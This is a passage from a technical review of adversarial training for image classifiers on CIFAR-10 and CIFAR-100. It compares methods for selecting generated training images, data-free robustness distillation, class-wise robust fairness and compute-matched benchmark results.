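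The random sample is necessary because a classifier trained on too many borderline images overfits to them. When Ghosh and colleagues kept 200,000 of a million DDPM images, the best mixture was 40% borderline and 60% random. When they kept a smaller share of the added SVHN images, a mixture with 60% borderline images worked best.

They compared this method with random selection and with a simpler rule that uses the classifier's confidence instead of the cluster distances, favouring the images with the lowest confidence. The table gives the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 under AutoAttack, which was 49.2% without generated images and 58.4% with all one million of them.

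| Share of the million DDPM images kept | Random | Lowest confidence | LCS-KM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.6% | 50.7% | 52.5% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| 20% | 54.2% | 55.0% | 57.2% |

Keeping a fifth of the images with LCS-KM lowered the score by 1.2 points, compared with 4.2 for a random fifth. Ghosh and colleagues think that selecting images by low confidence works less well because it picks out noisy outliers and because neural networks are often overconfident. Keeping 1% lowered the score by almost six points, even with the best method. If Pan and colleagues also selected from about a million images, their much better result must be due in large part to using the test images to guide selection.

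The gain from generated images looks unusually large here because the baseline is weak. Its clean accuracy and PGD score match those Carmon and colleagues reported for the original TRADES model, but its AutoAttack score is 49.2%, compared with about 53% for that model. The comparisons between selections of generated images do not depend on this baseline.

On SVHN, most of the added images seem unnecessary. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 74.8% with a tenth of the million DDPM images, chosen with LCS-KM, and 75.2% with all of them. Even a random fifth gave 74.0%. Ghosh and colleagues also tried the method on real chest X-rays, with a few hundred labelled images and several thousand unlabelled ones. Robust accuracy under PGD was 56% with a selected tenth of the unlabelled images, 53% with a random tenth and 58% with all of them.

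The quality of the selection depends on the network that supplies the features. Ghosh and colleagues found that CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text from the internet, can replace their own classifier with similar results. Using CLIP saves the time needed to train that classifier and helps when few images have labels. But a selection made with CLIP draws indirectly on a huge number of outside images, even though none of them enter the training pool.

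### Fewer images or fewer training steps?

Ghosh and colleagues report that their selection cuts the total running time to between a quarter and a third of the original. On one graphics processor, training took 57.1 hours with the full million generated images and 14.3 hours with a selected fifth. Training was faster only because they stopped after 100 epochs with the selected fifth, compared with 400 with the full million. They count 50,000 image presentations as one epoch whatever the size of the pool, so a smaller pool does not by itself shorten training.

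They also report results from training on the full pool and stopping after 100 epochs. The next table includes these runs and the same comparison for the 500,000 photographs that Carmon and colleagues selected. All figures are for a WRN-28-10 under AutoAttack. The stepwise schedule cuts the learning rate tenfold after epochs 75 and 90, while the cosine schedule lowers it gradually over the whole run.

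| Added images | Epochs | Schedule | With DDPM images | With photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth | 100 | Stepwise | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Fifth chosen with LCS-KM | 100 | Stepwise | 57.2% | 57.8% |
| All | 100 | Stepwise | 55.9% | 57.6% |
| All | 400 (photographs: 200) | Stepwise | 58.4% | 58.6% |
| All | 400 (photographs: 200) | Cosine | 59.9% | 59.8% |

For the same number of training steps, the selected DDPM images gave 1.3 points more than the full pool, so selecting images does more than shorten training. With photographs, however, the advantage was only 0.2 points, which is too small to mean much. Stopping training early would achieve almost the entire saving in that case.

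The loss from selection also depends on the full run used for comparison. It is 1.2 points against the stepwise schedule's 58.4%, but 2.7 points against the cosine schedule's 59.9%. The stepwise schedule is a poor choice for a long run because it keeps the learning rate at a hundredth of its initial value for the last 310 of 400 epochs. A cosine schedule planned for 100 epochs would be a stronger baseline for the selected fifth, but Ghosh and colleagues did not run one. They stopped the longer cosine run early, probably while its learning rate was still high, and it scored 48.6%.

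They interpret the early peak of the runs with selected images as faster convergence, but robust overfitting also produces an early peak. Their network without added images did best after about 75 epochs, the one with a tenth of the photographs after about 100, and the one with all of them after about 185. Wang and colleagues' runs with EDM images followed the same pattern. Training with a small pool takes fewer steps partly because further steps don't help the classifier.

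### The cost of selecting

LCS-KM itself takes little time. It took about an hour for a million images, roughly as long as seven epochs of adversarial training. Training the ordinary classifier takes another 55 minutes, which Ghosh and colleagues leave out of their totals because the full method needs the same classifier to assign pseudo-labels.

Generating the images takes longer than selecting them. LCS-KM can only choose from existing images, so keeping 200,000 requires generating a million first. Generation took 3.9 hours on the same processor, which brings the total to 19.1 hours, compared with 61.0 for training on the full million for 400 epochs. Training on all the images for 100 epochs would take about 18.2 hours including generation, so the 1.3 points gained from selection took about one additional hour.

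To avoid generating images only to discard them, Ghosh and colleagues also adapted the generator. They continued training a DDPM that had learned from CIFAR-10, with an additional term in its loss:

L = L_DDPM + λ · (d₂ − d₁)

L_DDPM is the generator's usual loss, and d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the features of a partly denoised image to the nearest and second-nearest cluster centres. Here the centres come from the original photographs, since the generated images don't exist yet. Minimising the second term pushes the generator towards images halfway between clusters, and λ sets the strength of that push. The adapted generator supplies the borderline images, and the unmodified one supplies the rest.

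With 200,000 images, this method reached 57.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, practically the same as selecting that many from a million, and took 15.7 hours overall. The adaptation took less than half an hour. More adaptation made the images less varied and harder to recognise, and robust accuracy fell. The time saved over ordinary selection would grow with the size of the pool, because generating 100 million images at the same speed would take more than 16 days.

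### Importance scores from a small sample

Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, choose images by how much the network's predictions for them change during training. They adapted an existing score called dynamic uncertainty. In every epoch, they record the probability p that the network gives to the correct class of each attacked training image. For every window of ten consecutive epochs, they then compute the standard deviation

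P = √( Σ (p − μ)² / 9 )

where μ is the average of p in that window. An image's score is the average of P over all windows. If the probability alternates between 0.5 and 0.7, P is about 0.105. If it stays at 0.95, P is zero, and the method treats the image as one from which the network has little left to learn.

Computing these scores for millions of images would require training on all of them, which is the expense that pruning is meant to avoid. In tests with ordinary training, Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation*, found that scoring a full dataset and then training on the pruned one took longer than training on everything once. (This is a different Schmidt from the one who proposed the Gaussian model.)

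Nieth and colleagues therefore trained on a sample of 100,000 EDM images and, separately, on the CIFAR-10 training set, and scored only those images. They then used a pretrained network to compute features for these images and for 2 million other EDM images, and gave each of the 2 million the average score of its nearest scored neighbours. They kept the highest-scoring half and trained a WRN-28-10 with the recipe of Wang and colleagues.

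| Million EDM images used | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest classifier confidence (Wang and colleagues) | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| Random half of 2 million | 90.86% | 63.13% |
| Half with the highest scores | 91.22% | 62.29% |
| Half with the highest scores in each class | 90.50% | 63.56% |

The selection beat a random half of the images by 0.43 points when the number of images per class was fixed, but did worse than random selection when it was not. Repeated runs of the recipe by Wang and colleagues had a spread of 0.12 points, so the gain may be real, but it is small and came with slightly lower clean accuracy. At an ℓ2 limit of 128/255, class-balanced selection by score gave 81.28% and random selection gave 80.79%.

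Compared with choosing a random half, the confidence filter used by Wang and colleagues also contributed little, adding about 0.2 points at the ℓ∞ limit. At the ℓ2 limit, the filtered images did worse than random ones, with 79.98%. The success of EDM images was therefore not due to the filter. In a pool this large, a random choice is nearly as good as a careful one, which also explains how Wang and colleagues could report good results by favouring the clearest images and Ghosh and colleagues by favouring the most ambiguous.

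*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* reports a similar result for provably robust networks. It drew 1 million EDM images at random from 5 million, to avoid the bias that selecting them with a classifier could introduce. The best network did almost as well with these 1 million images as with all 5 million.

Nieth and colleagues did not train on the full 2 million images, so it is uncertain how much robustness they lost by discarding half of them. Wang and colleagues reached 64.05% with 5 million images and the same recipe, so the loss was probably no more than half a point. Discarding images did not shorten training, because every run had the same number of steps, and a run on all 2 million would have taken no longer. According to Schmidt and colleagues, extrapolating the scores added less than 6% to the computation.

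### When images are scarce

Pruning does save time when an epoch is one pass through a small dataset, but removing images then lowers robust accuracy much more. Nieth and colleagues removed part of CIFAR-10's 50,000 original photographs and trained without generated images. Removing the quarter with the lowest scores made training about one and a half times as fast and lowered robust accuracy from 54.19% to 52.58%. Removing a random quarter lowered it by 6.6 points. Removing the lower-scoring half lowered it by 13 points, more than the 9 lost by removing a random half.

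The scores must also come from an adversarially trained network. When Nieth and colleagues took them from an ordinary network instead, removing a quarter of the photographs lowered robust accuracy to 50.22%. The images that matter in ordinary training are evidently not always the ones that matter for robustness. This may limit LCS-KM too, since its features come from an ordinary classifier.

Extrapolation makes the scores much less accurate. In a test with 50,000 EDM images, the estimates correlated at 0.54 with the true scores and were too close to the average. On ImageNet, Schmidt and colleagues found that the errors were largest for unusual pictures, such as those with several objects or odd backgrounds. The table shows how the errors affected robust accuracy when Nieth and colleagues pruned the 50,000 EDM images.

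| Share removed | By true scores | By extrapolated scores | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.26% | 50.39% | 47.95% |
| 50% | 48.52% | 42.11% | 45.37% |

Training on 50,000 EDM images and no originals gave a robust accuracy of 53.32%, less than one point below the 54.19% from 50,000 originals. With 100,000 EDM images it was 56.34%. An EDM image is almost as useful for training as a photograph from the training set, at least when there are few of either. This makes it unlikely that generated images are mostly filler. They become dispensable in a pool of millions because many others resemble them, and because a classifier of this size, trained for 400 epochs, can't use them all.

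### Attacking only some of the images

Another way to save time is to keep every image but attack fewer of them. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attack only a quarter of each batch and train on the rest unaltered. They choose the quarter at random, but give a higher chance to images whose correct class scores close to the highest-scoring wrong class. They use the network's current scores on each batch, so they don't need a separate selection stage.

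With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10's original images, this gave 40.25% robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 38.02% when Ye and colleagues attacked every image and 30.23% when they chose the quarter without using the scores. Training took 199 minutes instead of 256, a 22% reduction, though they call it nearly twofold.

Both scores are low for this network. Rice and colleagues reached about 53% with a ResNet-18, though under a ten-step attack, so Ye and colleagues may have improved on a baseline well below what the network can reach. Ye and colleagues report no AutoAttack results for these runs. Their method could in principle be combined with a large generated pool, where it would reduce the computation needed each time an image is shown to the network, without changing the number of distinct images.

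## Training without any of the original images

All the methods described so far need the original training images, if only to train a generator. These images are not always available. A hospital may be unable to share the scans it used to train a robust classifier, or a company may have deleted its photographs and kept the network. Anyone who then wants a smaller robust network for a phone or camera has only the trained classifier to work from.

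Data-free distillation is meant for this situation, with the trained classifier as the teacher and the smaller network as the student. Distillation with the original photographs is a useful starting point for judging the effect of removing them.

### Distillation with the photographs

Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, trained small networks on the CIFAR-10 training set with a method called RSLAD. Its loss is

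(1 − α) · KL( S(x), T(x) ) + α · KL( S(x′), T(x) )

S(x) and T(x) are the class probabilities from the student and the teacher, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which TRADES also uses. PGD finds the altered image x′ by pushing the student's output as far from T(x) as it can. The formula is TRADES with the teacher's output replacing both the correct label and the student's own output on the unaltered image, so it needs images but no labels.

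The teacher, a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES, had a robust accuracy of 53.08%. A ResNet-18 student reached 51.49%, compared with 49.23% for the same network trained with TRADES and no teacher. The teacher has to be robust itself. When Zi and colleagues used the outputs of an ordinary classifier as targets, the student's robust accuracy was only 42.87%. Of six teachers, the WRN-34-10 produced the most robust ResNet-18, although two of the others were larger.

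### A generator that has never seen a photograph

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Out of Thin Air*, kept the teachers and students of this scheme and removed the photographs. (This Wang is neither the one behind DUCAT nor the one behind the EDM experiments.) Their method is called DFARD, for data-free adversarial robustness distillation. It adds a generator that takes a class label y and some random numbers and turns them into an image x̂. At first its images are meaningless, and it has no photographs to learn from, so it learns from how the two classifiers respond. Its loss combines two terms:

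L_cls = CE( T(x̂), y )

L_adv = − KL( T(x̂), S(x̂) )

CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the teacher confidently puts the image in the requested class. A teacher that learned from real ships will probably be most confident about images that share some features with them, so this term pulls the images towards the original data. The second term is small when the teacher and the student disagree, and it favours images from which the student still has something to learn. *Enhancing Data-Free Adversarial Distillation with Activation Regularization and Virtual Interpolation* (2021) describes such a scheme as a contest in which the generator widens the gap between the two classifiers and the student's training narrows it. ("Adversarial" refers to this contest there, not to attacks on images.)

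Suppose the teacher gives an image of a supposed ship a 90% probability of being one. If the student gives it 40%, the image does well on both terms. If the student also gives it 90%, the image does well only on the first. The balance between the terms is set by λ:

L_gen = λ · L_cls + (1 − λ) · L_adv

λ = 1 / (C · average confidence of the teacher)

C is the number of classes. For CIFAR-10, an average confidence of 40% gives a λ of 0.25, and 80% gives 0.125. The loss therefore gives relatively more weight to disagreement as the teacher becomes more certain about the images. Wang and colleagues argue that the student learns little beyond the label from an image the teacher is almost certain about, because the probabilities of the other classes are all close to zero.

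Robust accuracy was sensitive to this balance. With a fixed λ of 0.3, a ResNet-18 student reached 24.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. At 0.5 it reached 8.59%, and at 0.9 it labelled even unaltered test images no better than chance. The adaptive λ gave 30.06% robust accuracy.

DFARD also adjusts the temperature τ, which divides both networks' scores before they are converted to probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, which Wang and colleagues consider an easier target for a student early in training. They set τ to the number of classes times the average difference between the teacher's and the student's confidence, with a minimum of 1. With ten classes, a difference of 30 percentage points gives a temperature of 3, and a difference of 10 points or less gives a temperature of 1. Using this rule in the student's training as well as the generator's raised the result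 from 30.06% to 32.14%.

After each update of the generator, the student trains on five batches of its images. A ten-step PGD attack alters every image, and the student's loss is the divergence between the two networks' outputs for the altered version, x̂′:

L_KD = KL( T(x̂′), S(x̂′) )

A robust teacher gives nearly the same answer for an image and its altered version, so a student that matches the teacher on altered images must also be robust, at least around the images it trains on. The reported running times imply about 7,800 training rounds, in which the student trains on about 10 million images in total, as many as in 200 passes through CIFAR-10.

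### What the missing photographs cost

The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The figures for TRADES, ARD (an earlier distillation method) and RSLAD come from Zi and colleagues, and the rest come from Wang and colleagues. The CIFAR-100 teacher is a WRN-70-16 trained with Gowal and colleagues' 2020 recipe.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 |
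|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 53.08% | 53.08% | 30.03% | 30.03% |
| Photographs, no teacher (TRADES) | 49.23% | 47.17% | 23.94% | 24.16% |
| Photographs and teacher (ARD) | 49.19% | 48.34% | 25.65% | 25.53% |
| Photographs and teacher (RSLAD) | 51.49% | 50.17% | 26.70% | 26.12% |
| Teacher only, best of eight earlier generation methods | 27.93% | 24.99% | 17.38% | 15.82% |
| Teacher only (DFARD) | 32.14% | 27.90% | 19.19% | 17.04% |

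On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 is at most four points less robust than its teacher when trained on the photographs, and 21 points less robust when trained without them. ARD normally trains for 200 epochs, which is about the same number of image presentations as DFARD, so most of this difference must come from the images, not from shorter training. The photographs also improve robustness far more than the teacher does, since the same network is 17 points more robust with the photographs but no teacher than with the teacher but no photographs. DFARD's ResNet-18 also misclassifies a third of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, while the RSLAD student misclassifies about a sixth.

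Classifiers trained only on images from a diffusion model do far better than those trained with DFARD, but the diffusion models were themselves trained on photographs. DFARD's generator is trained without photographs, using the responses of a network that already recognises the objects, such as ships, that it must generate.

Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the loss. A robust network's output changes little when its input changes slightly, and generated images differ less from one another than photographs do, so the teacher's outputs vary less and the student can learn less from them. Wang and colleagues turn this into an upper limit on the knowledge transferred. The argument is loose because it treats the sum of the teacher's outputs as an amount of knowledge, and lowering the maximum does not prove that less knowledge is transferred. The point about variety is still plausible,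 since the classifier that Gowal and colleagues trained only on BigGAN's overly similar images also performed poorly.

Wang and colleagues chose the best version of each student by its accuracy under a PGD attack, presumably on real test images. Someone with no real images couldn't do that, and might not notice that a λ of 0.5 had ruined the student. Wang and colleagues recommend their self-adjusting settings mainly to save computing time on tuning, but the stronger reason for a user with no real images is that tuning may be impossible.

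The DFARD paper also presents the task as new, although *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021) had already reported robust students distilled without data from an adversarially trained teacher. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from the same year as DFARD, used even less access to the teacher. Its student received only the top class for each artificial image, not the probabilities, and reached 39.51% accuracy under AutoAttack, 8.4 points below the model it copied. The 21-point loss is therefore not inevitable when training without photographs. If a robust model answers queries from the public, outsiders may be able to copy its robustness.

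None of these students is evidence that robustness can be achieved with fewer images. DFARD's CIFAR-10 teacher was trained on all 50,000 photographs, so its student depends on as many real images as ordinary adversarial training does. With distillation, the photographs are used earlier, to train the teacher, and that training also takes computation. The generator takes little by comparison, adding about 14% to the time that distillation with the photographs would take. If the photographs are still available, training on them directly is a much better choice.

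### Why some classes are less robust than others

A classifier can be robust for ships and hardly robust for cats, a difference that average accuracy doesn't show. Class-wise robust fairness is how even robust accuracy is across the classes. One common measure is the robust accuracy of the worst class. Another is the normalised standard deviation (NSD), which is the standard deviation of the class accuracies divided by their mean, so lower is fairer. Two classes with accuracies of 30% and 50% have a mean of 40%, a standard deviation of 10 points and an NSD of 0.25.

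*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ResNet-18, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, that correctly classifies 71.9% of ships but only 21.2% of cats under a 20-step PGD attack. CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images for every class, so a shortage of cat images doesn't explain the difference.

Their explanation is that some classes are closer together than others. In the features of an ordinary classifier, cats are near dogs, birds and deer and far from automobiles and trucks. An attacker with the same perturbation limit for every image can therefore get a cat misclassified more easily than a truck. In the confusion matrix of a robust network, most errors under attack are among the animals, which fits this explanation. The training objective adds to the problem because adversarial training minimises the average loss over all images,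 and a network of limited capacity can often lower that average most easily by improving on classes that are already easy.

*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) shows how large the gaps are under AutoAttack and how far a change in the weighting can reduce them. Its method, FAAL, replaces the average over classes with

min over θ of max over q of Σ q_c · R_c(θ)

R_c is the loss under attack for class c, and q_c is that class's weight. The weights must add up to 1 and stay within a set distance of equal weights. The inner part of the formula finds the allowed weights that make the total loss largest, which gives more influence to classes with higher loss. Without the distance limit, training would concentrate too heavily on the worst class.

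| Training on the original CIFAR-10 images | Network | Average robust accuracy | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 52.51% | 23.2% |
| TRADES, then two epochs of FAAL with AWP | WRN-34-10 | 52.45% | 35.4% |
| TRADES and AWP | WRN-34-10 | 56.18% | 25.8% |
| Plain adversarial training | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 47.38% | 12.9% |
| TRADES | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 49.05% | 20.7% |
| FAAL | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 49.10% | 33.7% |

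Two additional epochs raised the TRADES network's accuracy on its worst class by 12 points and barely changed the average. A large part of the class gap on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from what the training optimises and can be removed without new images. AWP alone raised the average by 3.7 points and the worst class by 2.6, so it did not narrow the gap.

CIFAR-100 is much harder. With a ResNet-18, robust accuracy on the worst class is 1% after TRADES and 3% after FAAL. Each class has only 100 test images, so the two results differ by two images.

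### FERD

In *FERD*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in data-free distillation. They found that students from five earlier methods were weak on the same classes as the teacher, even though the generators had produced equal numbers of images for every class. They also found that attacks succeeded much more often at pushing images into some wrong classes than into others. For example, it was especially easy to get airplanes misclassified as trucks.

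FERD first changes how many images of each class the generator makes. It attacks a sample of generated images with PGD and computes a margin for each altered image x′, which is the teacher's output for the correct class minus its highest output for a wrong one:

m = T(x′)_y − max over j ≠ y of T(x′)_j

The difficulty of class c, D_c, is the average of −m over the images of that class. FERD then draws the labels for new images with the probabilities

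p_c = exp(D_c) / Σ exp(D_k)

If the average margin is −0.2 for cats and 0.8 for ships, the difficulties are 0.2 and −0.8. They differ by 1, so the generator makes about 2.7 times as many cat images as ship images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the share of cats rose from 10% to 31.4%. FAAL can only give more weight to some photographs in a fixed set, while a generator can produce more images of cats.

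The other changes concern what the images contain. FERD adds noise to the teacher's internal features for a generated image and learns how much noise each feature channel can take before the teacher stops recognising the class. It treats the channels that tolerate little noise as fragile and passes only those through the rest of the teacher to get a prediction. If this prediction is "dog" for a picture of a cat, an attacker can probably get the picture misclassified as a dog. A term in the generator's loss therefore pushes the prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes. The other terms reward images that the teacher assigns to the requested class, images on which teacher and student disagree, and images whose feature statistics match the averages and variances stored in the teacher's normalisation layers. Those stored values summarise the teacher's training data, so they retain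 a little information about the original images.

The attack during training changes too. At each step, it moves the image in the direction that increases

KL( T(x), T(x′) ) − γ · KL( U, T(x′) )

where U stands for equal probabilities and γ is 0.5. The first part pushes the teacher's output away from its original prediction, as an ordinary attack would. The second part keeps the altered image from heading straight for the most vulnerable wrong class. The student then learns to match the teacher's output for the unaltered image on both versions, as in RSLAD.

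The teacher for both datasets is a WRN-34-10. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for FERD and two of the methods Li and colleagues compared it with. DFHL comes from Yuan and colleagues, and Fast is a data-free method originally designed for ordinary accuracy. For CIFAR-100, the worst-class figure is the average over the worst tenth of classes.

| Student | Method | CIFAR-10 average | CIFAR-10 worst class | CIFAR-100 average | CIFAR-100 worst tenth |
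|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Fast | 33.19% | 17.6% | 18.27% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-18 | DFHL | 36.37% | 18.5% | 15.23% | 1.1% |
| ResNet-18 | FERD | 39.33% | 19.6% | 22.33% | 4.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | Fast | 18.38% | 6.9% | 9.52% | 0.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | DFHL | 32.60% | 13.7% | 12.99% | 0.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | FERD | 38.02% | 20.1% | 20.11% | 1.9% |

FERD has the highest average and worst-class accuracy in every column, but how much it improves fairness depends on the network. With MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, worst-class accuracy was 6.4 points higher than with DFHL. With ResNet-18, it was 1.1 points higher, or 11 test images out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. Average accuracy rose by three points with ResNet-18, so the gap between the average and the worst class grew slightly, although the NSD fell from 0.369 to 0.337.

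The strongest evidence for the re-weighting comes from tests with PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Re-weighting raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on its worst class from 34.6% to 38.6% and hardly changed the average. Li and colleagues did not repeat this comparison under AutoAttack. The complete method's average accuracy is 55.10% under PGD but 39.33% under AutoAttack. This gap of almost 16 points is unusually large (it is between three and five for Zi and colleagues' ResNet-18), so the PGD figures considerably overstate these students' robustness.

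FERD's 39.33% is also not directly comparable with DFARD's 32.14%. Li and colleagues did not test DFARD, and the two studies report different results for the methods they both tested. A ResNet-18 trained with ZSKT, an earlier data-free method, scored 26.68% in one study and 17.16% in the other. With Fast, it scored 25.42% and 33.19%, respectively. The later study used a different distillation loss and more than twice as many generated images.

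Compared with networks trained on the photographs, FERD does better on fairness than on average robustness. Its ResNet-18 is about ten points less robust on average than the PreAct-ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, but only one point less robust on its worst class. FAAL is still far ahead of FERD on both measures.

### Do added images widen the class gaps?

There is too little evidence to tell whether adding generated images to the original photographs makes robust accuracy more or less even across classes. The large experiments with DDPM and EDM images give averages over all classes. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) gives results by class for 17 public CIFAR-10 models, some of which used generated images, but its score is calculated without attacking the models. The score is the difference between a network's output for the correct class and its highest output for a wrong one,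 multiplied by a constant, and is zero for images the network misclassifies. Under certain assumptions, it is a lower bound on the ℓ2 change an attacker needs.

Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 models and dogs in the other four, so added data did not change which classes are difficult. The table compares five of the models. The range is the best class's score minus the worst class's, and the Gini coefficient measures inequality between classes relative to the average score, with 0 meaning that all classes score the same.

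| Model | Robust accuracy (ℓ2) | Average score | Range | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 recipe | 74.50% | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.192 |
| Gowal and colleagues, with outside photographs | 80.53% | 0.480 | 0.348 | 0.138 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, DDPM images, smaller network | 78.80% | 0.352 | 0.359 | 0.191 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, DDPM images, larger network | 80.42% | 0.381 | 0.360 | 0.178 |
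| Rebuffi and colleagues, with outside photographs | 82.32% | 0.465 | 0.333 | 0.135 |

The models with added data are about three times as unequal as the one without when inequality is measured by the range of scores. When it is measured by the Gini coefficient, the models with DDPM images are about as equal as the one without, and those with outside photographs are more equal. Shah and colleagues emphasise the range and conclude that more robust models tend to be less fair. But the range can only be large if the scores are large, and the scores depend heavily on how confident a network's outputs are. Another model in the study has a robust accuracy of 72.91%, lower than any in the table, but an average score of 0.488, higher than any in the table. The models also differ in size and training method, so even a reliable score could not isolate the effect of the added images.

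Adding generated images could widen or narrow the gap in robustness between classes. An ordinary classifier that assigns pseudo-labels probably confuses cats with dogs more often than ships with trucks, so the weakest classes may get the worst labels. But added images also reduce overfitting, which may help the difficult classes most. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained the same WRN-28-10 with zero to 50 million EDM images, and AutoAttack records a result for every test image. Counting those results by class would show whether the gap between ships and cats grows or shrinks as images are added.

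## The methods compared at equal budgets

RobustBench's extra-data column does not mark generated images, so readers cannot use it to find the classifiers that trained only on the benchmark's own images. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, ten of the 38 models trained on at least a million generated images and still have a cross under "extra data". RobustBench gives the number of generated images in a note on each of these entries.

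The top-ranked model, which is marked with a cross, was trained on 50 million generated images and scores 42.67%. The best entry with a cross but no note about generated images scores 32.52%, about ten points lower. It is a WRN-34-10 trained with the IKL loss and AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image transformations.

The label also affects later research. *VanillaBench* reports that nine of the robust CIFAR-100 models, or 23.7%, used additional data. Another ten used generated images, so half the leaderboard trained on something besides CIFAR-100's photographs.

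### Is a generated image extra data?

Wang and colleagues, who proposed DUCAT, object to generated images because producing them takes more computation and using them breaks a convention in adversarial training that a method should not add data.

The usual reply to the second point is that the generator was trained only on the benchmark's own training images. The other Wang group, which introduced EDM images into adversarial training, regards such images as learned data augmentation. I think that is right as far as the data are concerned, because CutMix also turns 50,000 photographs and some random numbers into new inputs, and nobody calls that a breach. The reply fails when the generator was trained on more than those images, as in the TinyImageNet experiment where a generator trained on all of ImageNet added almost ten points.

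The convention also allows outside photographs to influence results indirectly. HICAT, which corrects for misleading backgrounds, needs a mask showing where the object is. When Luo and colleagues replaced their usual mask maker with SAM, a general segmentation model trained on a very large outside collection, robust accuracy rose from 54.56% to 56.10%. The classifier still trained on the original 50,000 images. A rule against added training images would allow this but forbid images derived entirely from CIFAR-10, which seems backwards if the aim is to limit the data behind a result.

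The objection about computation is harder to answer. CutMix takes almost none, while generating data requires training a diffusion model and running it millions of times. Training the model only on CIFAR-10 doesn't reduce that computation.

### Equal time per epoch

Wang and colleagues say their comparison is fair because, at the same batch size, an epoch takes the same time with and without generated images. The time is the same by definition, because an epoch on CIFAR-10 always means showing the model 50,000 images, however large the pool. If 30% of each batch is original, 15,000 of those images are original and 35,000 are generated.

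In their main CIFAR-10 table, however, the baselines without generated images trained for 110 to 200 epochs, while their own models trained for 400 to 2,400. Training for 200 epochs takes 10 million image presentations, and training for 2,400 takes 120 million.

The longest run used 20 million generated images, which made up 80% of each batch. Generated images accounted for 96 million training presentations, so each was used about five times. The other 24 million presentations came from the 50,000 original images, each used about 480 times, compared with 200 times in a 200-epoch baseline. The longest run therefore differs from the baseline in its use of generated images, its total length and the number of times it repeats each original.

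The WRN-34-10 baseline, trained with TRADES and AWP, took more weight updates than the run of 120 million presentations, although it used far less computation. Its 10 million presentations came in batches of 128, so it took about 78,000 updates. The other run used batches of 2,048 and took about 59,000.

Training the baseline for twelve times as many epochs would probably not help, because it would overfit. A larger network is a better use of the computation, since the CutMix recipe gained 2.6 points from moving to a WRN-70-16. A comparison at equal compute should use each method's budget where it helps that method most.

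### The methods side by side

The table below collects the CIFAR-10 results at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The WideResNet classifiers' training compute is estimated with the FLOPs formula of Bartoldson and colleagues. For their largest model, the formula gives 1.4 × 10^21 FLOPs, consistent with their figure of over 10^21. The estimate for AWP is slightly too low because the formula leaves out the attack on the weights.

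The formula does not apply to transformers. The ViT-B/2 divides a CIFAR-10 image into 256 patches and applies most of its 85 million weights to each one. With the same ten-step attack, 100 million image presentations take about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs.

Generator compute is given in GPU-hours, or hours on one graphics processor. I scaled the EDM figures from the 11 hours that Wang and colleagues needed to sample 5 million images on four processors. For DDPM, published sampling times range from about 4 to 95 GPU-hours per million images. A question mark means I did not find the figure, as with the training compute for every diffusion model in the table.

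| Training | Network | Distinct training images | Presentations | Classifier compute (10^18 FLOPs) | Generator training + sampling (GPU-hours) | Real images seen by any model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES and AWP | WRN-34-10 | 50,000 | 10 million | 3.6 | None | 50,000 | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| CutMix and averaging | WRN-28-10 | 50,000 | 20 million | 5.7 | None | 50,000 | ? | 57.50% |
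| CutMix and averaging | WRN-70-16 | 50,000 | 20 million | 42 | None | 50,000 | ? | 60.07% |
| Alignment with EDM features | WRN-34-10 | 50,000 | 10 million | 3.8 | ? + 0 | 50,000 | 89.18% | 57.71% |
| Outside photographs (Carmon and colleagues) | WRN-28-10 | 550,000 | 10 million | 2.9 | None | About 1.5 million | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| EDM images | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 20 million | 5.7 | ? + 44 | 50,000 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
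| DDPM images | WRN-28-10 | 100 million | 100 million | 29 | ? + 390 to 9,500 | 50,000 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| EDM images | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 120 million | 34 | ? + 180 | 50,000 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| EDM images | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 100 million | 210 | ? + 440 | 50,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| EDM images | ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 100 million | About 120 | ? + 440 | 50,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
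| Images from three generators | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 500 million | 1,400 | ? + ? | At least 50,000 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
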